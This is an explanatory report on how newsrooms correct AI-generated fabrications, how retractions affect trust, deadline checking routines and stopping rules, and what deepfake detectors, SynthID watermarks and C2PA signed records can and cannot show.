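A late note can still discourage the next fake by making it less profitable. In March 2026 X said it would use notes to help identify members of its revenue-sharing programme who post unlabelled AI war footage, and would permanently suspend repeat offenders from the programme, according to 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026).

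### Which audiences each form of correction can reach

A news outlet that has published a fabrication can quietly change the item, delete it, add an editor's note or correct it on air. The choice determines who can learn what was false.

| Form of correction | Who can learn what was false | Who is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | Anyone who compares the old and new versions | Almost everyone who saw the original |
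| Deletion without a reason | Nobody, though people who return can see that the item has gone | Everyone who saw the original |
| Editor's note | Later readers, people who return and people who search for the item | Earlier readers who never return |
| On-air correction | People watching that programme | Viewers who are absent that day and people who saw the clip elsewhere |

A silent edit keeps the error from future readers but doesn't alert people who have already read it. It also causes problems for anyone who quoted the original, because the page no longer contains the quoted words. ZDF's online caption was slightly better because it disclosed that something had changed, but not that the family viewers had seen was AI-generated.

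Deletion is common on social media. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post on X if it had a public note. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026), a notice about the same study from its publisher, INFORMS, says they often did so quickly. Deleting a post stops it from misleading anyone else, but it also removes the note, so people who come back to check find neither the claim nor the correction. Wired's removal of Margaux Blanchard's article similarly left other editors uninformed.

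An editor's note, like the one in The New York Times about Pierre Poilievre, reaches people who later read the article online, but not those who read it only in print. An on-air apology, like ZDF's, reaches regular viewers who would never look up an old report. But a researcher or parliamentary aide who finds the report a year later will not know about the apology unless the page mentions it.

These forms of correction therefore work best together. A broadcaster can correct the error on the programme where it aired, add a permanent note to the online version, and post the correction from each of its accounts that shared the clip. This would still miss people who saw copies on other accounts.

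### What a retraction does to trust

An outlet that reaches more people with a correction may lose some of their trust. Freitag and colleagues tested this with 2,862 Americans. Everyone saw a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. They then saw a second feed that contained, depending on their group, a retraction by the CBC, a post by an outsider questioning the story, both or neither.

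The researchers measured the accuracy of participants' beliefs about the story and their trust in the CBC, each on a four-point scale. Compared with people who saw neither message, the changes were:

| Second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC retraction | +0.86 | –0.11 |
| Outsider's criticism | +0.16 | –0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | –0.17 |
| Both, criticism first | +0.57 | –0.14 |

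The retraction cut the share of people who thought the claim was accurate from 63.3% to 19.0%. It had a large effect on belief (*d* = 0.91) and a very small one on trust (*d* = 0.12). It worked much better than the outsider's post, partly because the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the outsider only asked why anyone had trusted the source. The retraction was less effective when the outsider's post was added, perhaps because the combination confused people.

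The experiment covered one story that few participants cared much about, from a broadcaster most of them barely knew. Freitag and colleagues measured trust immediately afterwards, so the loss of trust might fade within days, or it might grow if an outlet keeps issuing retractions. Americans with strong feelings about a well-known outlet might react differently.

Errors also reduced trust in later experiments, but these did not isolate the effect of admitting the error. Dawson, Bista and Wilson (2025), in *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, ran three experiments with 2,951 Americans. Participants read about a health agency, a fringe news site or a sports blog that had confidently given wrong health information and later retracted or reversed it. Trust fell in all three sources. But the comparison group read an unrelated story about the Academy Awards, and no one read about the error without the change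 of position, so the error alone could account for the entire fall.

Two other studies concern journalists who correct other people's claims. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reported two experiments with 1,472 people in Chile, in which political fact-checks made beliefs more accurate but lowered trust in the news, especially when they debunked claims that suited the reader's politics. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes a similar loss of trust when journalists debunked claims that participants had found plausible. These journalists had made no mistake, so some of the lost trust may come from readers' dislike of being told they were wrong. A retraction may provoke the same reaction, and it also reveals the outlet's own error.

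Freitag and colleagues cite surveys in which people said they value outlets that admit mistakes. They also cite a Swedish experiment in which adding a correction to a news story did not increase trust in the story, although the error was only about the cost of a water park.

### Whether lower trust is damage or a reasonable update

How far trust should fall after an outlet's error depends on how the person found out about it.

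Suppose a reader thinks an outlet is equally likely to be careful, with errors in 2% of its stories, or careless, with errors in 10%. If an outsider checks one story at random and finds it false, the chance that the outlet is careless rises from 50% to 83%. A published correction is weaker evidence of carelessness, because outlets choose whether to publish one. If careful outlets correct 80% of their errors and careless outlets correct 10%, a careful outlet will publish 16 corrections for every 1,000 stories and a careless one will publish 10. A reader who sees a correction should then lower the chance that the outlet is careless from 50% to 38% and trust it slightly more.

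If both kinds of outlet correct their errors equally often, the figure goes back to 83%. Readers seldom know these rates, and the most careless outlets may publish no corrections. Someone who judges outlets by how many corrections they see could easily trust the wrong ones.

In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, the small fall in trust looks reasonable. Most participants knew little about the CBC, and it had just admitted relying on a bad source for a serious claim. The fall was largest among people who trusted the media most, who had presumably expected fewer errors. But we can't tell whether participants ended up trusting the CBC too much or too little, because nobody compared their trust with its actual record.

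A loss of trust in outlets that did nothing wrong is harder to defend. Dawson and colleagues found that one source's error never made people trust its rivals more, and in several cases it made them trust every source less. A little of this wider distrust may be sensible if the sources rely on the same information, but otherwise a broadcaster's AI error gives people no reason to doubt its competitors.

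### Whether candour costs more than concealment

Freitag and colleagues found that trust in the CBC fell by 0.06 points when only an outsider criticised the story, and by 0.14 when the CBC then retracted it as well. Retracting before the outsider spoke did not help either. An editor who cared only about reputation might at first conclude that it is better to ignore critics.

However, the outsider in the experiment raised questions without proving anything, and nobody caught the CBC hiding a mistake. Being caught could damage trust much more. Suppose that admitting an error lowers trust by 0.11 points, as in the experiment, and that being caught hiding one lowers it by three times as much. Hiding an error would then preserve more trust on average only if the chance of exposure were below one in three.

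The chance of being found out is often high with AI fabrications, because the outlet has published the evidence itself. Anyone could see the Sora watermark on ZDF's clip or look up the invented books in the Chicago Sun-Times. The risk is probably lower than the known cases suggest, since successful concealment leaves no record. But an editor cannot know in advance whether a particular fabrication will be discovered.

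A newsroom that missed a watermark may only have been careless for an evening. It looks worse if the error is exposed and the newsroom's explanation changes within days, as ZDF's did, because viewers then have a reason to doubt what it says about its own mistakes, including any later correction. A prompt and complete account avoids this further loss of trust, but it is unlikely to prevent the loss caused by the error itself.

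An outlet that stays silent also leaves its audience believing something false, and its trust ratings don't capture that harm. In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, a retraction after outside criticism corrected participants' beliefs by 0.41 points more than the criticism alone and lowered trust by a further 0.08 points. Members of the research team wrote in Nieman Lab that outlets should be willing to risk a short-term loss of credibility.

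## Checking routines that fit a deadline

Corrections often don't reach the people a fabrication has misled, so a few minutes of checking before publication can do more good than a careful apology afterwards. But newsrooms have little time to check. Henk van Ess, a Dutch specialist in online investigation, made a fake political scandal in 28 minutes for eight dollars, with news anchors, protest footage and an invented mayor. He describes it in the *AI Detection Reporting Guide*, written for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, and says that traditional fact-checking takes hours or days. Newsrooms can't fully investigate every clip at that pace, but they can do the quickest checks first and decide in advance when to stop.

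### Seven checks in order of cost

The first checks in this table need only a search engine, while the later ones depend on other people or slow comparison. The times are rough estimates.

| Check | Rough time | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the first poster | 2–5 minutes | Known hoaxers, jokes, labels lost in copying | A fake from a respectable-looking account |
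| Search for earlier copies | 2–5 minutes | Old footage with a new caption | A fabrication made today |
| Search the supposed publisher's archive | 2–5 minutes | Invented front pages and articles | Material that names no publisher |
| Contact the source | 5 minutes to ask, longer for a reply | Claims that the supposed author or subject can disprove | A source who lies or is mistaken |
| Match place and time to other footage | 10–60 minutes | Invented scenes, altered details, wrong dates | Events that only one person filmed |
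| Confirm the contributor's identity | 10–60 minutes | Invented authors and witnesses | A real person offering a fake |
| Check quotations against a recording | A few minutes each, once somebody has the recording | Invented words, paraphrases in quotation marks | Remarks that nobody recorded |

Checkers look for the first poster early so that they have somebody to contact. They can also check whether the account has posted doubtful material before, as GIJN advises local newsrooms to do. But an account that looks credible is weak evidence that its posts are genuine. The research organisation ISD found about two dozen X accounts that regularly posted AI-generated material during the 2026 Iran war and together drew more than a billion views. Many of them had blue verification badges, according to The Star's *It's International Fact-Checking Day. Refresh your AI identification skills* (2026).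 The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, gives the example of a misleading post about migrants from a verified account that was about five years old.

A search for earlier copies can settle the matter if it finds one, as it would have with ZDF's Florida clip, but finding none is much weaker evidence. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) notes that reverse image search works only once several versions of an image are online. A search will find no earlier copies of a clip made an hour ago, whether it is genuine or AI-generated.

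A checker contacting a source should find the phone number independently, because a forger will readily supply a false one. For suspicious audio, van Ess recommends calling back on the official number and asking questions that only the real person could answer.

Matching a clip to other footage is slower, but it works even when the fake has no visible flaws. Checking the season and weather also helps. Van Ess describes an AI-generated video, made from a 2023 photograph, of a supposed Israeli missile strike on Evin Prison in Iran. The shrubs were bare, although the strike had supposedly taken place in summer. The other footage must come from somebody unconnected with the person who supplied the clip, and a lack of such independence was the problem with the flag video in Oregon. The footage should also have a known origin, because one person can quickly fabricate a whole scandal and two anonymous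 clips that agree may have the same maker.

Newsrooms should confirm a contributor's identity before publication rather than rely on an odd invoice to expose a false author afterwards. A short video call helps, as does talking to an editor who has met the writer. For quotations, the editor can ask the reporter for the recording or transcript and check the wording against it. That would have caught the words The New York Times wrongly attributed to Pierre Poilievre.

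These checks aim to establish where an item came from, because proving that it is fake is often impossible. The charity Full Fact says in *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* that it often has to call material "likely" or "almost certainly" AI-generated because it cannot rule out every other explanation. An editor who publishes anything not proved fake will therefore publish many fakes.

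### One clip and forty minutes

Suppose that at 5.20 p.m. a television producer finds a 14-second clip of a police van hitting a protester in a city square. Her programme starts at 6. A local politician has posted the clip with a caption claiming that the driver shouted "Run them over", and the post has two million views.

The producer saves the clip and its link in case the post disappears, then searches for the name of the square and sorts the results by date. By 5.25 p.m. she has found an earlier copy, posted at 3.52 by a woman whose account is six years old and mostly about cycling. The woman's caption doesn't mention shouting, so the quotation appeared somewhere between her post and the politician's.

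The producer messages the woman and asks a colleague to phone the police. While they wait, she runs three frames through a reverse image search, then searches for mirror images of them, because people who reuse old footage often flip it. She finds no older copies. That makes the clip less likely to be a well-known old video, but it is almost no help in telling whether AI made it. She skips the archive check because the clip carries no publisher's name.

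By 5.33 she has matched a tram stop and a bakery sign to street-level photographs of the square, and the wet pavement fits the day's weather. A forger could have copied all of this from real pictures, so she looks for footage from another camera. The local newspaper streamed the march live, and at 3.47 p.m. its recording shows the same van from the other side and the same man falling. It also shows him getting up and walking away after the clip ends.

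The woman replies at 5.41. On a video call she shows the original file on her phone, between two other pictures of the march, and gives her name and permission to use the clip. She heard no shouting. The police confirm that a van struck somebody but won't discuss the driver. The sound on the clip is too muffled to make out any words.

At 5.50 the editor approves the clip, adds the part of the livestream where the man gets up, and cuts the quotation. If the woman had not replied, the programme could have used footage from the newspaper alone, with its permission.

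Two people did this in half an hour. One person would have taken longer, because the phone calls overlapped with the searches. If AI had made the clip, the first three checks might have turned up nothing wrong, but the livestream would have exposed it by showing the square at 3.47 with no van.

### Why fact-checkers leave the page

The best-known evidence for looking elsewhere before judging a source comes from a study of how people evaluate websites. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live web pages while thinking aloud. Historians evaluate sources for a living, so the researchers had reason to expect them to do well.

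In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, but its website looks like that of a neutral medical body. In another task, participants tried to find out who was behind minimumwage.com. The site names a research institute as its sponsor, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute.

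| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving its first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Share who identified the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to identify it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The times cover only the people who left the page or found the firm, so they exclude the two historians and nine students who never left the College's page.

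The fact-checkers were faster because they only glanced at a page before opening new tabs to search for the organisation behind it, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One spent eight seconds on the College's page, then searched for the College by name and reached an accurate verdict in under two minutes. Most of the historians stayed on the College's website and judged it by what they found there. Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's references, and several took them as a sign that they could trust the article.

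These were small groups, and the fact-checkers did this kind of work every day. Both sites also had a respectable design that concealed an agenda, so leaving them to search elsewhere was bound to help. But two of the historians did so as quickly as the fact-checkers and also recognized the agenda behind the College's site, which suggests that the method matters more than the profession.

The tasks involved no pictures or video, but people can make the same mistake with both. An aide who studied the fake Telegraph front page for spelling errors was making the same mistake as the historians who read the College's article. Searching the newspaper's archive was the equivalent of opening a new tab. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) write in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* that lateral reading can mean looking for an existing fact-check,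 tracing the original source or finding out who is making the claim. The easiest checks in the routine apply much the same methods to a clip.

People can learn lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), high school teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months. The 271 students who took them improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reported that college students also improved after online lessons, but it only compared students before and after, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with an untaught group.

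*Judging a text by its author* (Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to judge sources and found a moderate average benefit (0.42 standard deviations), with the largest effects for lateral reading. The results varied so much that a new course could plausibly have a large effect or none. In a trial with 2,666 German adults, a brief lesson in lateral reading brought only a small improvement, and two weeks later those who took it did no better than the control group. A single training day is therefore unlikely to change a newsroom's habits for long unless staff practise the method at work.

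### How journalists use detection software

For *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024), researchers at the University of Mississippi and the Rochester Institute of Technology put 24 American journalists through invented breaking-news scenarios, using a format borrowed from the game Dungeons & Dragons. The journalists chose how to verify a video, could use a deepfake detector the researchers had built, and decided whether to publish.

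Journalists usually began with traditional methods such as contacting established sources, and turned to a deepfake detector when they hit an obstacle such as lack of time, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024). They also checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large social or political impact. A few relied too heavily on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression.

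A different problem arose when the detector contradicted participants' other checks. *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), published in CJR by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, quotes the researchers' observation that participants then became less sure of those checks. Some even became suspicious of other characters in the scenario. Using the detector could therefore lead people to doubt good evidence, as well as to rely on the tool when they lacked other evidence.

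A newsroom can limit both problems by deciding beforehand how it will use a detector's result. A sensible rule is to run more checks on an item that scores high, but never to clear one because it scores low. The researchers' call for caution about releasing such tools is more persuasive because they built the software themselves.

Specialist fact-checkers have been sceptical of detectors too. In interviews between November 2021 and March 2022, 15 of them said they mostly relied on searching for earlier copies, watching video frame by frame and working out where a scene was filmed. One asked what a software score of 67% wrong was supposed to mean for an image. The fact-checkers had seen few political deepfakes and thought real footage with a false caption caused far more trouble.

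Their view of deepfakes is out of date because the interviews took place before realistic image and video generators became widely available. Their methods are less dated, because checking where a clip came from works on both recycled footage and AI fabrications, and a checker often does not know at the start which one it is. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) likewise describes newsroom verification as combining tracing the first post, examining the file and comparing it with independent evidence, with a detector's score as only one part.

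### What haste does to judgement

Two experiments have tested how time pressure affects people's ability to recognise false news. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) asked 760 Americans to judge 32 headlines, half of them false. People with no time limit were right 72.7% of the time, while those with six seconds per headline were right 69.6% of the time. Time pressure made people worse at telling true from false but no more inclined to believe headlines in general.

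The difference is small, but so was the pressure. In a pilot without a time limit, the median answer took only 6.9 seconds.

*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips, 2026) followed 110 people for two weeks. Three times a day, their phones showed them new headlines, some of which AI had altered to make them false. Limiting reading time to seven seconds raised the perceived accuracy of false headlines by about 0.22 points on a five-point scale, even though participants then had unlimited time to answer. The limit had no clear effect on the perceived accuracy of true headlines.

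Both experiments tested members of the public reacting to headlines, whereas an editor on deadline has minutes rather than seconds. Newsrooms may therefore learn more from the participants under no pressure, who still misjudged 27% of the headlines. Looking at an item for longer helps a little, but spending that time on a search helps more.

None of these studies measured journalists checking real items against a real deadline or counted the fakes that got through. The role-play exercise came closest, but participants had no career or scoop at stake. Raemy and Puppis (2025), in *The impacts of deepfakes on journalism*, note that there is little empirical knowledge of how deepfakes affect the profession, and their own study relies on interviews. Bendahan Bitton, Ötting and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of deepfake technology for journalistic practice*, also relied on interviews, and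 concluded from 20 of them that journalists need stronger traditional fact-checking skills. Interviews are good evidence of what journalists think they do, which may differ from what they do close to a deadline.

### When to stop checking

An editor can always run one more check, so a routine needs a stopping rule. It is worth running the next check as long as:

chance of a fake × chance that the check catches it × cost of error > cost of delay

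The left side is the harm the check is expected to prevent. The costs can be in any unit, such as money or points an editor assigns, as long as the unit is the same for both.

Suppose a clip has a 10% chance of being fake, the next check would catch 80% of fakes, and broadcasting a fake would do 50 points of harm. On average, the check would prevent 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 points of harm. If the delay would do 2 points of harm, the editor should run the check.

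If the clip passes, it is less likely to be fake. Of every 1,000 such clips, 100 are fake, and 20 of those pass. Assuming the check never rejects a genuine clip, the 900 genuine ones pass too, so about 2% of the 920 that pass are fake. Another equally good check that makes unrelated mistakes would gain only 0.02 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.8 points. That is less than the 2 points lost to the delay, so the editor should publish.

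With these values, the check is worth doing whenever the chance of a fake is above 5%. That threshold is lower when a mistake would do more harm. If the clip shows a candidate taking a bribe two days before an election, and a mistake would lose 500 points, the check has a net benefit of 8 points even when the chance of a fake is only 2%.

Under this rule, some of the politicians' mistakes are hard to excuse. Senator Durbin spoke four days after Alex Pretti's death. His office could easily have spared five minutes for a check, and even a very small chance of a fake would have justified it.

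The formula leaves out, among other things, the loss when a check wrongly rejects a genuine clip. If the check in the example rejected 10% of genuine clips, and each rejection meant a loss of 10 points, the editor would have to subtract 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 from the original benefit of 4. The check would still be worth running, with a benefit of 3.1.

An editor who judges each check separately may also stop too soon. Finding the person who first posted the material may catch few fakes by itself, but without that step there may be nobody to phone. It makes sense to treat steps that depend on each other as one check and compare their combined benefit with their combined delay.

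The hardest part is estimating the chance that a clip is fake. An editor who badly wants to run it may persuade herself that the chance is 2% when a colleague would say 20%. A newsroom can reduce this temptation by setting rough starting estimates in advance, for example a higher one for dramatic clips from strangers than for footage from its own camera crews.

### Options between publishing and waiting

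An editor who doubts a clip close to a deadline can usually still run the story. If other evidence supports it, the programme can leave the clip out or replace it with verified footage, even if that footage is duller. ZDF could have done either with its report on immigration raids.

A newsroom can also run the story without the clip. Viewers then have the news, so holding back the clip may subtract only 0.5 points instead of 2. The second check in the example, which is worth 0.8 points, then makes sense, and the newsroom can add the clip later if it passes.

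This does not work when the clip itself is the news. In January 2024 a recording circulated in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He denied making them, and several local outlets told their audiences that the recording was unverified. But many reporters went to Pikesville to interview parents, and CJR concludes that the coverage amplified the allegation. The principal received death threats. Investigators later found that a disgruntled employee had made the recording with AI voice cloning.

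The word "unverified" was accurate but did little to protect the principal, because the coverage itself suggested that the claim deserved attention. Local reporters could not easily have checked the recording themselves, since the police consulted two forensic experts and the FBI. But the reporters could have said that the school had put its principal on leave during an investigation, and left out the alleged remarks until somebody had authenticated the recording.

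Waiting can also harm people when a recording is genuine. If the principal had said those things, parents would have had good reason to want to know quickly. The case for waiting is strongest when the clip accuses a named person, no other evidence supports it, and nothing dangerous will happen in the meantime. A video of a burst dam would be different, because people downstream might need to leave before anyone could verify it. Even then, a newsroom could phone the emergency services and report what they say while it checks the video.

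### Who has the power to hold an item

A checking routine works only if someone is responsible for running it. ZDF now requires staff to document where footage comes from, and a rule like that is stronger if one named person on each shift must confirm the record before broadcast. That person should not be the one who found the item or wants to use it, and should hold any item whose record is blank.

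The checker also needs the power to stop an item, because otherwise a producer with a six o'clock slot to fill will win most arguments. A senior editor could overrule the checker, but only by writing down the reason and taking responsibility for the decision. Approval should cover only the pictures and clips that were checked, so anyone who adds a new clip to an approved report has to send it back to the checker. Material from another newsroom should count as unchecked until somebody there explains how they verified it.

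A political office can use a simpler version of the same arrangement. One aide records the source of every picture and quotation in a speech, and can remove any without a source. The aide needs the politician's backing in advance, since few junior staff will volunteer to cut a senator's best material just before a speech.

Giving one person this job can cause problems. A small newsroom may have only one editor on duty at night, and colleagues may stop checking for themselves once somebody else is responsible. The night editor could phone a colleague at home or at a partner newsroom about the few items that would do serious damage if false. Reporters should still have to record where they found their material, so that the checker tests their work instead of doing it for them.

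Checkers will hold too many items if they are blamed only for mistakes, and too few if they are blamed only for delays. A log of each held item, with how long the checks took and what they found, would show whether a checker is holding too many or too few. After a few months, the newsroom could also use the log to replace the invented numbers in the stopping rule with its own.

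## What detection tools and source records can show as fakes improve

An editor deciding whether to run another check has to estimate how many fakes it would catch. Checks that rely on looking closely at a clip never caught very many, and they now catch even fewer.

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed British participants five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw a skilfully made deepfake among the five without being warned. About 33% of them noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34% of people who saw only real videos. Another group was told beforehand that at least one video was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of them selected just the deepfake, and nearly half selected more than one video.

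These participants may still have been fairly good at judging each video. Someone who is right about each clip 74% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will get all five right only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). At that accuracy, someone who scrolls through dozens of clips a day would misjudge several of them.

*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) found that people recognised between 72% and 87% of political deepfakes, so a rate of about 74% would also fit its results. People did worst when software rather than an actor had produced the voice. In one experiment they were right about 64% of silent videos and 86% of videos with sound, so better artificial voices remove one of the most useful clues.

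### How well people recognise newer fakes

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people on 18 real and 18 AI-made clips, all without sound. Participants identified as AI-made only 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had generated from written descriptions, but 79% of those that another model had made by animating still pictures. They also mistook 36% of the real clips for AI, including about half of the real nature scenes.

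Sarfraz and colleagues describe a general bias towards suspecting AI, but judging from their averages, participants answered "AI" for slightly less than half of the clips. The study also used only six clips per technique, which designers had picked as the best of several attempts.

Results for still pictures vary even more. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54% accuracy on deliberately difficult pictures, barely better than guessing. But in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85.2% on portraits from generators available in July 2025. The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap. The difficult set may be the better guide for a newsroom, because a forger can generate fifty pictures and post only the most convincing one.

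Groups may do better than individuals at spotting fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit forum whose members judge suspicious media together. But a group still needs some fault to find, and an expert told CBS News in July 2026 that obvious ones, such as distorted fingers and unnatural eyes, had largely disappeared (*Can you spot an AI image?*).

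### How detectors work and how often they are right

Developers train a detector on large numbers of real and AI-made pictures until it can tell them apart by statistical patterns, many of which people cannot see. For example, many generators enlarge a small picture in stages, which can leave faint, regular traces. The detector gives each picture a score, and those that score above a set threshold count as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real pictures.

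Detectors often fail on fakes from new generators, which leave different traces from those in the training data. Ordinary processing can also hide the traces. Pirogov and Artemev (2025) found in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* that compressing or enhancing a picture could significantly reduce detectors' performance, and social media platforms compress almost everything.

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political images and videos that had circulated online. The best commercial tool classified about 93.5% of the images correctly. However, 86% of the images were fake, so labelling every image fake would have scored 86%, and only four of the nine commercial image tools beat that. Labelling every video fake would have scored 81.5%, which none of the three commercial video tools matched. One of them, Hive, missed about two thirds of the fake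 videos.

*VendorBench-100*, a more recent test by Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), ran 36 detectors on 100 images chosen to be difficult and found a different mix of mistakes. Three of the five commercial tools flagged none of the 21 real pictures but missed 65% to 75% of the fakes. Another, Neural Defend, caught nearly all the fakes but wrongly flagged three real pictures. One general-purpose AI model was right 71% of the time even though it called every real picture fake. The test is small and its images are harder than most that newsrooms receive, but it shows why a company's overall accuracy figure is little use without separate error rates for real and fake pictures.

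In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) of the news-rating company NewsGuard tested five detectors on 15 genuine photographs connected with the Iran war. Ten of the 75 verdicts (13.3%) were false alarms, six of them from a single tool, ScamAI. Sightengine raised none, but it recognised only five of 15 photographs that NewsGuard had seriously altered with AI, for instance by adding a missile strike. At least one tool disagreed with the rest on 35 of the 45 pictures in the audit, so consulting several tools often did not settle whether a picture was genuine.

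Detectors can improve too. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned a free detector better, raising its accuracy on fakes that circulated in 2024 to 81%, about level with the leading commercial detector. But each new generator can undo some of that progress.

### Why most of a detector's flags can be wrong

Even a very good detector can be wrong about most of the items it flags if fakes are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. Out of 10,000 items, the results would be:

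| | 10% of items are fake | 1% of items are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Genuine items flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 68% | 16% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has far more genuine items for it to flag by mistake. Bayes' rule applies here just as it does to the value of an outlet's endorsement. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is fake by 19 (95 ÷ 5), so odds that start at 1 to 99 rise to only about 1 to 5.

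Real tools may do worse than this. Lin and colleagues' figures imply that the best image detector caught 94.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged four of the 32 real images, or 12.5%. At those rates, if one image in ten were fake, only 46% of the images it flagged would be fake. The estimate is very rough because there were so few real images, and some of those were in the collection because people had already mistaken them for deepfakes.

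A clean result can also be weak evidence that an item is real. In Deshmukh and colleagues' test, Hive flagged no real pictures but caught only 30% of the fakes. If 10% of a newsroom's items are fake and Hive performs the same way on them, a clean result lowers the chance that an item is fake only from 10% to about 7%.

A newsroom can make a detector's flags more reliable by testing only items it already has reason to doubt, such as a dramatic clip from a new account. A larger share of those items will be fake, so a larger share of the flags will be right. Running every picture through a detector mostly creates extra work and some unfounded suspicion.

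### What an invisible watermark shows

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork because the company that runs the generator deliberately adds a signal. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to a picture that people cannot see but matching software can read. Google designed the mark to survive cropping, compression and screenshots (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). It survived in a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell, who had gone into hospital in June 2026, even though people had shared the picture as screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

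A watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's tool made or edited the file, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that AI wasn't used, because the forger may have chosen a generator that doesn't add watermarks. Coverage is growing, with OpenAI adopting Google's SynthID watermark in May 2026 and Google opening a public detector in October that also recognises some partners' content (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). But the detector covers only four companies (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), so forgers can avoid it by using another company's generator.

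The software that reads the mark can also make mistakes. In July 2026, *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) showed that Google's Gemini chatbot repeated its result for the first file in a conversation when Schenk uploaded a second one. A genuine photograph could therefore appear to carry a watermark because the user had checked an AI picture first. Google fixed the fault that month. In October, Full Fact reported in *Google updates AI detector after Full Fact investigation* (2026) that Google's detector had classed five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied that they were. Google then updated the tool.

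### What a signed record shows

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes a standard for recording a file's history. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record of how it made or changed the file. It calculates a short code from the picture and the record, and signs the code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody changes the picture or the record afterwards, the signed code no longer matches them.

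A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key vouched for the record and that nobody has altered the file since, but the caption can still be false. A camera could validly sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing an AI picture. A signed photograph of a 2022 arrest in Florida would still mislead viewers if a broadcaster presented it as an immigration raid.

Usually there will be no record to check, because a screenshot doesn't preserve the record and a forger has no reason to attach an honest one. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that both signed records and watermarks depend on companies choosing to use them. Lin and colleagues worry that labels based on such systems could lead people to trust anything unlabelled.

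Watermarks and signed records therefore serve different purposes. A watermark can expose a fake if its maker used a generator that adds watermarks, perhaps without knowing that it does. A signed record is more useful to an honest photographer who wants to prove where a picture came from. OpenAI's public checking tool looks for both, but only those added by OpenAI's own products.

### The Khanna photograph

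On 28 November 2026 Representative Ro Khanna posted a picture of a football afternoon with his father and was mocked for it that weekend. OpenAI's tool found a SynthID watermark in the picture, according to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026). Khanna explained the next day that he had used AI to blur some family photographs in the room, and posted another version with those photographs blocked out. The tool found no watermark in the second version, and Hive's detector rated it unlikely to be AI-generated.

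Those two clean results prove little by themselves. Khanna's explanation is convincing mainly because it accounts for the watermark and because he could quickly produce a matching picture without one. He also assured people that an odd-looking vent in the room "is really like that", which suggests that some of them had mistaken it for a sign of AI.

The watermark was good evidence that somebody had used AI on the file. It was not evidence that Khanna and his father had missed the game. Whether AI was used and whether a picture shows what people say it shows are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur:

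| | The picture shows what people say it shows | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI used | Khanna's football photograph | ZDF's Sora clip of a family being separated |
| No AI used | The clip of Nafisa Fai with an upside-down flag | ZDF's Florida clip from 2022 |

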